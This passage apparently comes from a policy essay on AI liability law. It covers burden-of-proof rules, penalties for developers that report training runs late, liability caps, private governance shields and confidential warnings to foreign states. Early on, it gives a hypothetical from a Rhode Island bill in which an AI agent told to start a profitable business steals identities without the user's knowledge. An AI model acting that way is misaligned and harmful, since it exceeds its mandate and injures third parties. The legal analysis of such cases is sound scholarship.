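Lawmakers have already considered shifting the burden of proof in AI cases. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes European reforms and academic proposals that would do this, although the EU never adopted its planned directive on AI liability. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) defends a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design. Under the bill, if a user told an AI agent to start a profitable business and it stole people's identities without the user's knowledge, the victims would have to show that a human who did this would be liable, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay. If the wrong depends on a state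 of mind, such as an intention to deceive, and the court would infer that state of mind in a person who acted the same way, it would presume the same of the AI system unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

This rule would apply whether or not the developer had given notice. If a legislature thought this too harsh to apply to every developer, it could limit the rule to those that hadn't given notice.

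### A lower penalty for coming forward late

If confessing brings the full fine, a developer that has missed the deadline will keep quiet and hope not to be caught. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, study penalties for people who report their own offences. They find that self-reporting saves the authorities the expense of catching these people, who exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one. People will confess only if the penalty for doing so isn't much above what they would expect to pay by staying silent.

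Suppose filing notice on time costs a developer $30 million, the fine for not filing is $200 million, and officials catch 30 percent of developers who don't file. Staying silent then carries an expected fine of $60 million, so a developer would confess if the penalty for confessing were lower than that. But if that penalty were below $30 million, developers could plan from the start to finish the run in secret and confess afterwards. A penalty between $30 million and $60 million would encourage confessions without making it cheaper to confess late than to file on time. With a fine of only $100 million, the expected fine would be $30 million, so any penalty low enough to attract confessions would also make confessing late cheaper than filing on time. A legislature that wants to be lenient to developers who confess late therefore needs a heavier fine for those who never confess and are caught.

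A daily fine can discourage a developer that has already failed to give notice from coming forward, because the amount it would owe grows with each month of silence. After two years at the American merger rate, a developer that confessed would owe about $39 million for certain, while one that kept quiet would have a 30 percent chance of owing that much or somewhat more.

EPA received 11,000 late reports after it offered reduced penalties in 1991, which suggests that companies respond to such offers. But if the offers recur often, companies will wait for the next one. A discount that is always available, but only until an investigation begins, gives them more reason to report promptly. Either way, the public gives up part of the fine, and a report made after training comes too late for officials to improve the safeguards during the run.

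### A liability limit for developers that file

The law can also reward notice by limiting what a developer owes after a disaster. Suppose a developer that files can't owe more than $10 billion. Its expected damages are then $40 million, compared with $100 million if it doesn't file. The $60 million saving is enough to make it file. Any limit below $12.5 billion would also lead it to file. A limit of $20 billion or more would have no effect, because the developer can't pay more than $20 billion.

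This reward reduces victims' expected compensation. In the example, they are still better off, because their expected harm falls by $200 million and their expected compensation by only $60 million. If officials ignored the notice and the risk stayed the same, victims would lose $50 million in expected compensation.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the closest existing proposal, though it concerns oversight in general. It would protect developers from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models if they accept supervision by a private body. Developers would remain liable for other harms and under statutes such as consumer protection law. A weaker version would give them a presumption in their favour that plaintiffs could overcome.

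California considered a similar bill, SB 813, which failed in 2026. Weil reports that Connecticut has set up a trial in which certification by an approved private body will help a company in court without shielding it completely. He objects to full shields because they give a company little reason to do more than the shield requires. This objection is even stronger if a company could earn the shield by filing a form. A legislature could reduce the problem by removing the protection from any developer that filed a false notice or behaved recklessly afterwards.

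Weil and Trout disagree about whether to cap developers' liability. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout would set a cap well above what developers could pay and require them to insure up to it. He thinks a cap far above about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful. Weil answers that a cap suits nuclear power because regulators know how to make a plant safe, but that no regulator knows how to make a very capable AI system safe. He wants developers or their insurers to carry the whole risk. If that is politically impossible, a cap reserved for developers that give notice would at least encourage them to give it.

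### Passing notice on to other states

These measures mostly protect people in the country where the developer works, because foreign victims are less likely to collect damages. Tran describes how an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The case never went ahead, but even in this small dispute it was hard to determine which country's courts and laws should apply. If foreign victims in the example had only a 10 percent chance of making the developer pay, notice would save it $4 million. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. He also warns that liability has little influence on governments, so it would not make a state announce its own training run.

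A State of origin that wants to warn other countries has to do so without discouraging its own developers from filing. With confidential filing, the developer in the example is only $5 million better off giving notice. If it expected to lose more than $5 million from foreign governments leaking the file, it would go back to staying silent.

The state of origin could keep the full file and write a separate warning for other countries, which don't need to know the data centre's location, the training data or the exact number of FLOP to protect their hospitals. In the warning, it could say that a very large model will probably be ready in the second half of the year, that officials expect it to be good at finding flaws in software, and which systems to repair first. It could leave out the developer's name if there are enough large developers to make identification difficult. Officials could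 send an update after testing the model. This would fit the International Law Commission's rule that a state protecting industrial secrets must still provide as much information as it can.

A short warning contains less information for other governments to steal, but it also makes the State of origin's claims harder to check. A rival might suspect that the State of origin had understated the danger, or exaggerated it to win concessions. The two governments could let a few agreed experts read the full file in the State of origin, without copying it, and check whether the warning was accurate. The developer would then have to trust the experts as well as its own regulator, and if it didn't, it would again expect greater losses from leaks.
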